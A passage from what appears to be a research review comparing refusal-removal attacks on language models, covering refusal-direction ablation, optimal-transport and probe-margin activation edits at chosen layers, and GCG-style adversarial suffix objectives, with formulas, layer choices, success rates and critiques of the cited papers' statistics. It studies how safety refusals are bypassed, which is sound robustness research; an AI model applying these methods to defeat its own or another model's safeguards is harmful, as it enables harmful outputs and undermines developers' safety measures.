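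The experiment shows that the attacker need not edit layer 12, but it doesn't show that editing one layer is insufficient, because the third edit still covers 31 layers. The result doesn't require redundancy either. Whatever layer 12 writes stays in the residual stream, so the edit at layer 13 can remove most of it if the two layers' directions are similar. The five-layer model behaves the same way. If the attacker cuts after every layer except layer 3, which writes more of the signal than any other, the cut after layer 4 removes what layer 3 wrote and the model complies, even in the version with repair and copying. Testing whether editing one layer is enough requires an experiment that edits only one layer.

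The success rates are also too close to the maximum to rank the three edits. The author read the three answers that phrase matching had counted as refusals and found that the model had complied in all of them. One contained the word "cannot" in a sentence that was not a refusal.

The refusal scores do differ between the edits. A lower score means the model is less likely to start its answer with a refusal, and one direction used everywhere scored lower than 32 directions each fitted to its own layer. If the project used the same log-odds measure as Arditi and colleagues, a score of −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% that the first token begins a refusal, and −0.98 to about 27%.

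That is surprising because there is a strong case in concept erasure for fitting an eraser to each layer. One possible reason is that the author measured all 32 directions on the unedited model, whereas concept scrubbing measures each one after editing the layers before it. Another is that some layers' directions capture differences in topic or wording between the two sets of prompts and have little to do with refusal. The author used one model and did not test either explanation.

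### Where the best site is

An attacker who edits only a few layers has to know which ones. Even global ablation depends on where the attacker measured the direction. The layer that Arditi and colleagues selected varied a lot between models. It was 26% of the way through Llama-2-70B, 38% through Llama 3 8B, 50% through Gemma 7B and 78% through Qwen 72B. They excluded the last fifth of each model because ablating a direction taken from there might only block the words that usually open a refusal.

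The best token position also varied. For nine of the 13 models, the best direction came from the last token before the answer. For Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models it came from the fifth-last token, which marks the end of the user's turn, and for Gemma 2B it came from the second-last. A layer that works for one model or token position is therefore not a reliable choice for another.

These are the best places to measure a direction for use at every layer. The best layers to edit could be different, though in Qwen 1.8B they were close to where the direction was measured. The direction came from layer 15, and ablating it at layers 14 to 17 was enough.

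### Richer edits at one or two layers

Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) report in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* that editing one or two well-chosen layers substantially outperforms editing the full network. This is the strongest published claim for local editing.

Their edit is more elaborate than ablation. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Nanfack and colleagues use it to give harmful activations the same average and the same spread as harmless ones. Along a single direction, and assuming bell-shaped distributions, a projection p becomes:

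p' = m₀ + (s₀ / s₁) × (p − m₁)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the projections on harmful prompts, and m₀ and s₀ are those on harmless prompts. If the averages are 6.4 and 1.4, as in the earlier example, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, a harmful prompt's projection of 7 moves to 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.7. Ablation would move every prompt's projection to 0. The full method matches the spread at once along the few directions in which the activations vary most.

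The researchers estimated the edit from 128 training samples, tuned it on 32 more and tested it on the 159 HarmBench requests, without system prompts. Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. They measured damage to the model by its perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and a value of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely tokens. The table gives the ASR, with perplexity in brackets.

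| Model | Perplexity, no edit | Global ablation | Transport, one layer | Transport, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.21 | 70.65% (9.16) | 77.12% (9.36) | 80.42% (15.93) |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.01 | 46.49% (8.04) | 79.25% (8.41) | 83.81% (9.40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.68 | 72.69% (8.75) | 74.69% (9.18) | 83.49% (10.61) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.55 | 77.94% (7.94) | 79.40% (9.40) | 81.76% (10.56) |
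| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.63 | 79.45% (6.72) | 84.43% (8.16), or 69.81% | 83.81% (7.54) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.41 | 57.55% (6.44) | 45.75% (6.55) | 75.94% (6.99) |

The two-layer edit beat global ablation on all six models, by 4 to 37 percentage points. The one-layer edit beat global ablation on all three Llama models but was 12 points worse than it on Qwen2.5-32B.

The paper reports no results for applying the transport edit at every layer. Its only attack on the full network is ablation along one direction, so the comparison changes both the type of edit and the number of layers edited. Transport at every layer might work better than transport at two layers, or it might make the model's output incoherent. Without that experiment, the claim that local editing outperforms global editing is unproven.

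The type of edit appears to matter a great deal. One-layer transport still reached 81.1% on Llama-2-13B when it used only one direction to match the spread, so the additional directions can't explain much of its lead over global ablation. However, even this version moves the average harmful activation to the average harmless one, whereas ablation sets a projection to 0. Marshall and colleagues recommended the same change of target for reasons unrelated to the number of layers edited.

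The 33-point gap on Llama-2-13B may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Nanfack and colleagues searched layers 15 to 25 for the best direction, and found that global ablation reached 46.5% with a direction from layer 24 but only 26.4% with one from layer 22. Arditi and colleagues had chosen layer 26 for this model and reported 61.0% without a system prompt. They used a different judge, and the two papers may count layers differently, so the results aren't directly comparable. But since moving two layers changed the result by 20 points, a search that stopped at layer 25 could have missed a better direction. On the other two Llama models, the one-layer edit led by only 6 and 2 points.

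The paper's best evidence about scope is its comparison of one-layer and two-layer edits, because both use the same kind of edit. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, adding the second layer raised the ASR from 45.75% to 75.94%, which suggests that editing one layer this way is too little for that model. The ASR rose by 9 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by between 2 and 5 points on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B. The gain on Qwen2.5-14B is unclear because the paper gives two different one-layer scores. The researchers tuned the layers and the number of directions on validation prompts, so the one-layer and two-layer edits may differ in more than scope.

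Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, most importantly those for one-layer transport on Qwen2.5-14B. The results table gives 84.43%, while the text gives 69.81% and describes the edit as worse than global ablation. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper better. A separate test of single layers in this model peaked at 66.7%, and the results table highlights the two-layer score of 83.81% as the model's best, although 84.43% is higher. If 69.81% is correct, one-layer transport scores lower than global ablation on two of the three Qwen models.

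The two-layer score is also odd because Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B have exactly the same entry, 83.81% with a standard error of 0.16. This could be a copying mistake or a coincidence. With only 159 requests and four runs, a model would get these numbers if three runs had 133 successes and the fourth had 134. The text describes an edit that leaves most directions unchanged, but the printed formula would replace everything outside the chosen directions with a constant. The models' nearly normal perplexity suggests that the code follows the text.

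### The cost of a strong local edit

In these experiments, edits at one or two layers usually disrupted the model more than edits at every layer. Global ablation hardly changed perplexity on any of the six models, while two-layer transport raised it from 9.21 to 15.93 on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on a set of ordinary instructions and answers rose from 6.12 to 24.66, although this varied widely between runs.

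One-layer transport also lowered Llama-2-13B's score on school mathematics problems from 27.98% to 21.38%, though its score on a broad knowledge test fell by only 0.3 points. Arditi and colleagues applied global ablation to the same model, with a somewhat different test setup, and its mathematics score barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.3%.

The size of the change at each site seems to matter more here than the number of sites. Ablation removes one component out of several thousand, and that component may already be small on harmless text. Transport moves the whole average and reshapes the distribution. The damage grew quickly as Nanfack and colleagues matched the spread along more directions. With ten directions at one layer, Llama-2-13B's perplexity reached 45.1. The attack success rate was 100% when measured by phrase matching but 76.1% when measured by Llama Guard 2, which was lower than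 with one direction.

### How the result changes with depth

Nanfack and colleagues also applied the one-layer edit at 12 depths in Llama-2-13B and 14 in Qwen2.5-14B, using two directions each time. Only the location of the edit changes, so this is a good test of the prediction that a middle range of layers works best. The judge was again Llama Guard 2.

| Approximate depth | Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) |
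|---|---|---|
| 12% | layer 5: 0.6% | layer 6: 2.5% |
| 25–28% | layer 11: 34.0% | layer 12: 5.0% |
| 35–38% | layer 14: 40.3% | layer 18: 14.5% |
| 43% | layer 17: 82.4% | layer 21: 43.4% |
| 50% | layer 20: 79.9% | layer 24: 61.0% |
| 62–65% | layer 26: 73.0% | layer 30: 66.7% |
| 80% | layer 32: 74.8% | layer 39: 27.7% |
| 95% | layer 38: 81.8% | layer 45: 23.3% |

Qwen2.5-14B matches the prediction well. Early edits fail, and the attack success rate (ASR) climbs to a peak a little past the middle of the model, then falls. Early edits could fail because the refusal signal is not there yet or because later layers rebuild it, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The later decline is consistent with the model having already passed the signal on before those layers.

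Llama-2-13B's ASR stays high to the end, but its scores at the late layers are misleading. After the edit at layer 38, the model answered by repeating "Sure" over and over, which Nanfack and colleagues report happened for all 159 requests. Llama Guard 2 still counted 81.8% of these answers as harmful. At layer 32, their sample answer repeats one sentence more than 15 times. At layer 17 the answers were coherent, with a perplexity of 8.59, compared with 14.90 at layer 38.

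If Llama Guard 2 counts a repeated "Sure" as harmful, it may also have counted some broken answers from the two-layer edit as harmful, especially on the models whose perplexity rose most. Such errors would inflate the scores for global ablation less, because it barely affects perplexity.

Even so, the depth profiles are good evidence that location matters. With the same scope and kind of edit, the ASR on Llama-2-13B ranges from 0.6% at layer 5 to 82.4% at layer 17, where the answers are coherent. A researcher who tried only layer 5 would wrongly conclude that local attacks don't work.

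### More directions and different targets

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, also edit a single layer, but along two directions, one intended to represent the detection of harm and the other the act of refusing. On Llama-2-7B they edit layer 16, halfway through the model, and report much lower success at other layers. The edit succeeded on 95.96% of AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and 92% of HarmBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

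Zhang and Sun compare a HarmBench ASR of 91.8% for their edit with 22.6% for global ablation. The 22.6% matches the figure that Arditi and colleagues obtained with Llama 2's system prompt and HarmBench's classifier, so the two numbers come from different judges. Zhang and Sun also list 79.9% for global ablation without the system prompt, next to 93.0% for their own edit with a simplified chat template. The apparent advantage is then 13 points instead of 69, and the judges still differ.

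Their tests of each direction alone are more useful for the question of scope, because the layer stays fixed. On AdvBench, editing only the refusal direction gave an ASR of 1.34%, and editing only the harm direction gave 11.34%. Editing one layer was therefore enough on AdvBench only when both directions were edited. On HarmBench, however, editing the refusal direction alone gave an ASR of 73%. The researchers don't explain why the results differ so much between the two benchmarks. Scope can't be the reason, since it was the same in both tests.

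The two directions also seem to overlap. Reversing the order of the two steps lowered the ASR to 2.11%. If the directions were at right angles, the order would not matter, because changing an activation along one would not change its projection onto the other.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) keep the edits global but vary the number of directions. They represent refusal with several related directions, each based on a different cluster of harmful prompts, and ablate two to seven of them at every layer. As judged by HarmBench's classifier, this outperformed global ablation of a single direction. The result supports the earlier suggestion that adding directions may help when editing more layers does not.

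The target value is the subject of Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*. They train a probe at each layer, a linear classifier that predicts from the activation whether the model will refuse. Writing w for the probe's direction, with length 1, and b for its constant, the probe predicts refusal when w·x + b is above 0. Their edit pushes the activation past this boundary by a chosen margin m:

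x' = x − (w·x + b + m) w

In the running example, a natural boundary is halfway between the two averages, at a projection of 3.9. With a margin of 2, every activation ends up at 1.9, on the side where the probe predicts an answer.

Piras and colleagues argue that ordinary ablation moves activations only as far as the boundary, which would make it the weakest edit that can work. This is correct for a probe whose constant is 0, but such a probe may not separate the two groups. In the example, both averages are positive, so a boundary at 0 would put harmful and harmless prompts on the same side, and ablation would move activations 3.9 past the better boundary. Whether ablation goes too far or not far enough depends on where harmless activations lie at each layer.

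Their attack achieved higher success rates than earlier refusal-ablation methods across 15 models, including reasoning models and models that accept images. A search chooses which layers to edit and how large a margin to use at each, and it can skip layers where editing would be useless or would make the answers incoherent. This seems a sensible compromise between local and global scope, but the improvement could come from the margins, the probes or the choice of layers.

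They also compared two ways of shifting the activations at every token position. One recalculates the shift at each token. The other calculates it once, at the last token of the prompt, and adds the same shift everywhere. The second worked as well or better, so measuring at one position can be enough. Both versions edit every position, so the comparison doesn't show whether editing only one would be enough. None of the studies in this section compares an edit at one position with the same edit at every position, so the prediction that the narrower edit should do worse remains untested here.

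### Success on unseen prompts

Edits also work well on requests the attacker did not use to find them. Arditi and colleagues measured all their success rates on held-out prompts. Zhang and Sun took their directions from one benchmark and tested them on others. Their success rate on AdvBench was 95.96% with 100 prompt pairs and 84.88% with only 10.

Success was also fairly even across types of harm. When Nanfack and colleagues split their results for Qwen2.5-14B into six categories, the ASR ranged from 81.8% for misinformation to 92.0% for chemical and biological requests. The training prompts covered similar risks, so this does not test unseen categories.

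Both local and global edits can therefore generalise to held-out prompts. It is less clear whether one generalises better than the other. Comparing them would require success rates on both training and held-out prompts for the same edit at several scopes, and these studies report only the held-out rates. The two experiments that came closest to changing only the scope used too few prompts, or reported too few numbers, to settle the question.

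### From edits to attackers who control only text

An edit shows what happens if the refusal signal changes at certain sites, but not whether any text can produce that change. A one-layer edit at every position also changes activations at the request's own tokens, which a suffix cannot do. So even if such an edit succeeds, a suffix with a one-layer objective may still fail.

Text attacks can outperform edits to activations. Arditi and colleagues compared the two with system prompts in place, using HarmBench's classifier to judge the outputs. GCG suffixes optimised separately for each request did better than global ablation on all three Llama 2 models.

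| Model | Global ablation | GCG, one suffix per request | GCG, universal suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.6% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.9% | 28.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.4% | 36.0% | 5.5% |

GCG optimizes for an agreeable opening to the model's reply, not for any change to the refusal direction, so it may get around refusal in ways that removing one direction doesn't. The suffixes in the middle column also had an advantage because each was optimized for a single request, while the ablation used one direction for all requests. Universal suffixes, which use one suffix for all requests, scored about the same as the ablation.

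The edits give a text attacker a list of promising targets. Arditi and colleagues found a suffix for Qwen 1.8B that suppressed the refusal direction at the last token, so text can produce at least part of the change that an edit makes. In that model, removing the direction at layers 14 to 17 worked about as well as removing it at every layer. A suffix objective restricted to those layers would have a sixth as many terms as one covering all 24, and would leave out the early layers, where removing the direction made little difference.

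## The experiment that varied the scope of a suffix attack, and its reversed conclusion

Cakar and colleagues directly tested how scope affects a text attack. They kept the model and the search method the same and varied which activation sites the search was set to suppress. They described the experiment in three papers between December 2025 and June 2026. In the second paper, they concluded that targeting a single site works better than targeting the whole forward pass, and in the third they concluded the opposite.

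The experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, so the scores are poor evidence about how well current models resist such attacks. The comparison between scopes still bears on the choice between a local and a global suffix attack.

### Five objectives for the same search

The experiment used GCG's search but replaced its usual loss, which rewards an agreeable opening, with five losses based on projections onto the refusal direction.

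p(l, t) is the projection at layer l and token position t. The local objectives are built around the site of the refusal direction, which is layer 14 at the last token of the prompt. The site counts are for a prompt of 50 tokens, including the suffix.

| Objective | What the search lowers | Sites | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | p(14, last)² | 1 | Suppressing the signal at one site is enough |
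| Negative | p(14, last) | 1 | Pushing that site below zero works better than bringing it to zero |
| Layer | average of p(14, t)² over all positions | 50 | The signal at other positions of that layer matters too |
| Token | average of p(l, last)² over all layers | 32 | The signal at other layers of that position matters too |
| All | average of p(l, t)² over all layers and positions | 1,600 | The model uses the signal throughout the forward pass |

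Here is a small example with three layers and the last three token positions, all of which the suffix can affect. Suppose the projections are:

| | Third-last token | Second-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 14 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 15 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Single is then 4² = 16 and Negative is 4. Layer is (1 + 4 + 16) / 3 = 7, Token is (4 + 16 + 25) / 3 = 15, and All is the mean of all nine squares, 60 / 9 ≈ 6.7.

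Suppose the search must choose between two token swaps. Swap A lowers the 4 to 2 and the 5 to 4. Swap B leaves the 4 alone and lowers each of the other eight projections by 1. Swap A lowers Single to 4, while swap B leaves it at 16, so a search using Single picks A. Swap A brings All to 39 / 9 ≈ 4.3, while swap B brings it to 36 / 9 = 4, so a search using All picks B. The two searches start from the same suffix and candidates but produce different suffixes.

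Negative differs from Single only in its target. Single is lowest when the projection is exactly 0, so if the projection reached −3, raising it would improve the score. Negative has no minimum, so a projection further below zero always scores better. None of the five objectives uses the average projection of harmless prompts, the target Marshall and colleagues recommended for activation edits.

For each objective, the researchers optimised one universal suffix on a set of harmful prompts and kept the version with the lowest loss during the search. They appended it to held-out prompts and judged the answers with phrase matching, a Llama Guard model and HarmBench's classifier. For comparison, they tested an ordinary GCG suffix, the prompts without a suffix, and global ablation of the refusal direction.

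### Three papers and two conclusions

Kehe, Cakar and Guan (2025) presented the first results in *Improving GCG*, a paper for a Harvard course on AI alignment. Measured by phrase matching, Single succeeded on 82% of the held-out prompts, GCG on 76% and All on 75%. Since Single beat GCG, they suggested that targeting activations might make a short search more effective. They also noted that success was low overall and thought the search had been too short to converge.

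The second paper, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, was written for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract goes further than the course paper, reporting that suppressing refusal at one site is more effective than suppressing it globally. It describes this as a sign that safety representations are "causally localized rather than redundantly distributed".

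The third paper appeared on 23 June 2026 in the proceedings of a symposium series run by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, and a preprint followed in July. The All attack now scored 91% by phrase matching and the Single attack 84%. Cakar and colleagues concluded that safety representations are distributed across the forward pass. The abstract differs from the workshop version's only in its two sentences about scope.

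This table compares the results of the course paper with those of the symposium version, as percentages of held-out prompts.

| Attack | Phrases, 2025 | Llama Guard, 2025 | HarmBench, 2025 | Phrases, 2026 | Llama Guard, 2026 | HarmBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Single | 82 | 4 | 6 | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Negative | 82 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer | 71 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 3 | 1 |
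| Token | 74 | 0 | 1 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 75 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| GCG | 76 | 0 | 1 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Global ablation | 98 | 50 | 56 | 98 | 54 | 62 |

Even a clear result would not establish either conclusion about the model. If Single works best, refusal may still depend on many sites, because a suffix optimised for one site also changes activations elsewhere. If All works best, one site may still be decisive, and the wider objective may just have been a better way to change activations there.

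### What changed between the versions

At least three things changed between the course paper and the symposium version.

The first is the direction used in Token and All, the two objectives that cover every layer. In the course paper, they measured the projection at each layer along that layer's own refusal direction. In the symposium version, they used layer 14's direction at every layer.

This could help for two reasons. The original versions of Token and All included the directions of the last few layers, which Arditi and colleagues had excluded, so a suffix could have lowered the loss partly by changing how the model phrases a refusal. The course project on Llama 3.1 8B, *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, also favoured using one layer's direction everywhere over using each layer's own.

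The second change is to the training prompts. In the course paper, Kehe and colleagues optimised the five activation-based suffixes on the training part of Arditi and colleagues' dataset, but the GCG suffix on AdvBench. The symposium version uses AdvBench for all the suffixes. This makes its comparison with GCG fairer, because Single's lead over GCG in the course paper could have come from its training prompts.

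The third change is to one of the judges. The course paper used Llama Guard 2. The symposium version's results table names Llama Guard 4, although its text still describes Llama Guard 2. This change can't explain the reversal, because the reversal appears under phrase matching, which doesn't use Llama Guard.

The scores allow a rough check on the first change, the switch to layer 14's direction. If this change raised All by 16 points, it should probably have raised Token too, since Token also covers every layer, but Token rose by only 2 points. Layer rose by 10 points even though it used layer 14's direction in both versions. The new training prompts or chance can therefore shift a score by more than the 7-point gap between All and Single.

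Global ablation uses no suffix, so neither the new suffix objectives nor the new training prompts should affect it. HarmBench's classifier was a judge in both versions, yet the score it gave global ablation rose from 56% to 62%. Either the researchers changed something else, or repeating the same test can shift a score by several points.

Every version changes more than one thing at a time, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Two more runs of All would help a lot to identify it, one with layer 14's direction and the old training prompts, and one with each layer's own direction and the new prompts.

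### Whether the gap could be chance

Suppose first that the only source of error is the choice of test prompts. If a suffix has a success rate of a on n prompts, the standard error of that rate is approximately:

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

With 100 test prompts, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for All's 91% and 3.7 for Single's 84%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 4.7 points, so the observed gap of 7 points is 1.5 standard errors. If the two suffixes were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 13% of the time.

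With 572 prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.9 points, so the gap is 3.6 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 comparisons. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the number of prompts.

The course paper doesn't give that number, but both versions draw their test prompts from the test part of the dataset from Arditi and colleagues. That part appears to combine 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, 159 from HarmBench and all 313 from the benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), for a total of 572. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap if the researchers used all 572, but it easily could if they used a sample of 100.

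This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both suffixes were tested on the same prompts. A better test would count the prompts on which only one suffix succeeded, and would probably give a smaller standard error.

However, the same calculation also supports the course paper's result. There, Single led All by 82% to 75%, also a gap of 7 points, which is 2.9 standard errors with 572 prompts. Both versions would have statistically clear results in opposite directions, so the choice of test prompts can't be the main source of uncertainty.

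A more serious problem is that the researchers tested only one suffix per objective. GCG picks which token swaps to try partly at random, so repeating a search can produce a different suffix with a different success rate. Testing one suffix on more prompts measures its success rate more precisely, but doesn't show how well another suffix found with the same objective would work.

If suffixes from the same objective typically differ from their average by 5 points, then even with 572 test prompts the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 7.3 points, slightly more than the gap. Nobody has measured this variation for the five objectives, so 5 points is an assumption, but it isn't an extreme one. Layer's score rose by 10 points between versions with the same formula. Cakar, Guan and Kehe report a success rate of 33.6% plus or minus 10.4 points for a different suffix attack on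 the model Gemma 3 4B.

Testing five or ten suffixes per objective would probably have told us more than adding test prompts.

### Overlap between training and test prompts

The test prompts may not all be unseen. StrongREJECT includes some prompts from earlier jailbreak benchmarks, and AdvBench is an older collection. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used both collections and kept only 288 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts after removing duplicates, which suggests that the other 25 also appear in AdvBench.

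If the symposium version's test set has 572 prompts, those 25 make up 4.4% of it. They could account for at most 4.4 points of the 7-point gap, and only if All succeeded on every one and Single failed on every one. Their effect is probably much smaller, because both suffixes were optimised on AdvBench and would benefit from any overlap. The other two benchmarks may also share prompts with AdvBench, so the total effect of overlap could exceed 4.4 points.

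The course paper has less of this problem because its five activation-based suffixes used the training prompts that Arditi and colleagues had already filtered for overlap.

Kehe and colleagues suggested that an objective based on the refusal direction might work better on new prompts than GCG does, because the direction comes from many examples, whereas GCG can overfit to particular target phrases. Testing this requires comparing success on training prompts with success on held-out prompts for each objective, but the results cover only the test prompts. The All version might have scored higher because it generalises better, or because it was better on every prompt, including those it was optimised on.

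### What the other judges found

The case for the global objective depends on phrase matching. HarmBench's classifier reverses the ranking of the two suffixes, giving Single a success rate of 4% and All a rate of 1%. With 572 prompts, that is about 23 successes against 6, a gap of 3.3 standard errors, which is nearly as strong a case for Single as phrase matching provides for All. Llama Guard gives All the higher rate, 9% to 6%, a gap of 1.9 standard errors.

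The scores show that neither suffix worked well, so there was little real success to compare. Because a few false alarms could produce scores this low, they don't establish that Single is the better attack.

For All, phrase matching counted 91% of answers as successes, while HarmBench's classifier counted 1%. About nine in ten answers contained no listed refusal phrase but, according to the classifier, did not provide the harmful content, so a suffix can raise the phrase-matching score without making the model comply.

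Cakar and colleagues describe All's 91% as approaching global ablation's 98%. By HarmBench's classifier, the comparison is 1% against 62%.

One possible reason is that a suffix can lower the projection without preserving the request. It could add so much unrelated text that the model no longer treats the prompt as a harmful request. The projection would fall and the model would stop refusing, but its answer would be about something else. Ablation is less likely to have this effect because it leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. GCG's original objective also helps preserve the request because its target phrase usually repeats what the user asked for.

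Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, that phrase matching substantially overestimated the success of suffix attacks. They tested GCG and a variant of it on three open models and used GPT-4o to judge what the answers meant. The symposium version has an extreme case of its own, in which one attack on the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 100% by phrase matching, but the model had become incoherent.

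The low scores also limit what the experiment can tell us about a fully developed attack. GCG scored only 0% or 1% by HarmBench's classifier, compared with 20.0% for universal GCG suffixes on the same model in the comparison by Arditi and colleagues. Differences in the prompts and setup could explain the gap, but so could too short a search, as Kehe and colleagues suspected. The experiment may therefore show which objective makes the fastest early progress, but not which would eventually produce the strongest suffix.

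### Success doesn't rise steadily with scope

If a wider scope helps because refusal is spread across the forward pass, widening it in one dimension should help too. Token extends Single to every layer, and Layer extends it to every position. Neither did better than Single in either version.

| Objective | Sites | Phrases, 2025 | Phrases, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 82% | 84% |
| Token | 32 | 74% | 76% |
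| Layer | 50 | 71% | 81% |
| All | 1,600 | 75% | 91% |

In the symposium version, success falls by 8 points from Single to Token and then rises by 15 points from Token to All. With 572 prompts, the drop from Single to Token is 3.4 standard errors, so the evidence that Token is worse than Single is about as strong as the evidence that All is better than Single.

Distributed refusal could explain why Token and Layer were no better than Single, but not why Token was worse. If attention can bring the refusal signal back from other positions and later layers can rebuild it, widening the attack across only positions or only layers might achieve nothing. Something like dilution would be needed to explain why Token was worse, but dilution should affect All the most, since it has by far the most terms.

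The two effects could balance in a way that makes scores go down and then up. But with one suffix per objective, variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

The result for Negative is easier to interpret, because it was no better than Single under any judge in either version. In the symposium version, for example, HarmBench's classifier gave Negative 3% and Single 4%. So pushing the projection below zero at the selected site didn't visibly help, at least in a short search. One possible reason is that the harmless average is above zero, in which case Single already aims too low.

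### Why the model-size results don't settle the question

The same papers include a second attack, Soft-GCG. While GCG uses a single token at each place in the suffix throughout the search, Soft-GCG starts with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each place. It then adjusts the weights gradually, which is much easier to do with gradients, and forces each mixture towards a single token as the search goes on. Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG is 33 times faster than GCG.

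They tested Soft-GCG on four models from Google's Gemma 3 family, released in 2025, and measured success by phrase matching.

| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 100%, with incoherent answers |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 57.7% ± 3.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 33.6% ± 10.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0% |

Cakar et al. suggest that larger models may spread their safety constraints across more directions or more of the network, which would make local suppression less effective.

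The results can't test this idea, because Soft-GCG has no local or global version. It uses GCG's objective, which doesn't measure the refusal direction at any site.

The abstract states that larger models resist both activation-based and suffix-based attacks. In the course paper, however, the researchers tested the five activation-based objectives only on Llama-2-7B-chat, and the Gemma 3 results in both versions come from Soft-GCG. The effect of scope on attacks against larger models is therefore unknown.

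Even if the trend is about model size, it has several possible causes. The researchers note that Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, and that they couldn't separate this from the effect of safety training. Every model in the family has the same vocabulary, so it doesn't by itself explain why the larger ones resisted better. Using a fixed amount of searching could explain it if larger models need more. Tan and colleagues also found that success fell with model size, but their three models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

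### Two explanations for a global advantage

Further runs are needed to confirm All's lead, but Cakar and colleagues offer two explanations for it in the body of the symposium paper. The first, which is the only one the abstract mentions, is that the model represents refusal across many layers and positions, so an attack has to suppress it in many places. The second is that a wide objective gives the search a richer gradient signal.

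The second explanation concerns the search rather than the model. At each step, the search uses gradients to estimate which token swaps will lower the loss. With Single, the estimate depends on how each swap changes one projection. With All, it depends on how each swap changes projections throughout the forward pass, so a swap that weakens refusal in general may be easier to identify. All could then find a better suffix even if only one site determined whether the model refuses.

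Measuring the projection at layer 14 and the last token after both searches would help distinguish the explanations. If All's suffix lowers that projection more than Single's suffix does, the wide objective is a better way to reach the local target. If All's suffix leaves the projection higher but still produces more harmful answers, the signal at other sites must matter. Running the searches for longer would also help, because an advantage that comes only from better guidance should shrink as both searches converge.

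The course paper includes one measurement from inside the model, but it doesn't resolve this question. Kehe and colleagues compared the activations on prompts with a suffix to those on prompts without one under global ablation. They calculated the Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two grids of numbers.

| Prompts | Distance from ablated activations |
|---|---|
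| No suffix | about 360 |
| Negative | about 380 |
| Single, Layer | about 390 |
| All, Token, GCG | about 430 |

None of the suffixes brought the activations closer to the ablated ones than they were with no suffix. All's suffix left them as far away as GCG's did, even though GCG ignores the refusal direction. But this distance covers every component of every activation, and a suffix changes many things besides refusal, so a suffix could remove the refusal signal completely and still increase the distance.

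Kehe and colleagues conclude that ablation makes a tiny change and that the suffixes make much larger ones. The distances don't clearly support this. If the first row compares the same prompts with and without ablation, ablation alone moves the activations by about 360, which isn't tiny compared with 430. They also report cosine similarities, but several are slightly above 1, which is mathematically impossible. Rounding errors probably affected these values, and the researchers treat them as uninformative.

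The five objectives also leave a large gap in scope, since each covers either one layer or all 32, and either one position or all of them. None is limited to a few neighbouring layers, the scope that was enough for ablation in Qwen 1.8B.

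## Suffixes aimed at a few chosen layers, tested on unseen prompts

Several other text attacks limit their objectives to a few layers, a few token positions or both. The most informative is in Akar's bachelor's thesis (ETH Zürich, August 2026), because he tested each universal suffix on the prompts he had optimised it on and on held-out ones.

### An edit as the target

Akar's search tries to reproduce the activations that an edit would have caused. He computes a refusal direction at each of four layers in the middle and later parts of the model, such as layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. He runs a harmful prompt without a suffix, subtracts the direction at those layers and at the template tokens between the request and the answer, and records the activations there. He then searches for a suffix that brings the unedited model's activations close to the recorded ones:

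loss = sum over the four layers and the template positions of ‖activation with suffix − target activation‖²

With five template tokens, for example, this objective would cover 20 sites. It is local in both layers and positions, though much wider than a single site.

The template tokens are useful because they are the same for every prompt. Requests differ in length and wording, and the tokens of an answer change from run to run, so neither provides positions that correspond across prompts. The template tokens also sit between the suffix and the answer, so the suffix can affect all of them. A universal suffix has to lower the summed loss over many prompts, and with fixed tokens each prompt contributes the same kind of terms to that sum. Each target starts from the prompt's own activations, so the targets differ, but the shift and its location are the same for all prompts. *Universal Jailbreak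 Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traces the effect of GCG suffixes to information that flows from the suffix into the last template tokens.

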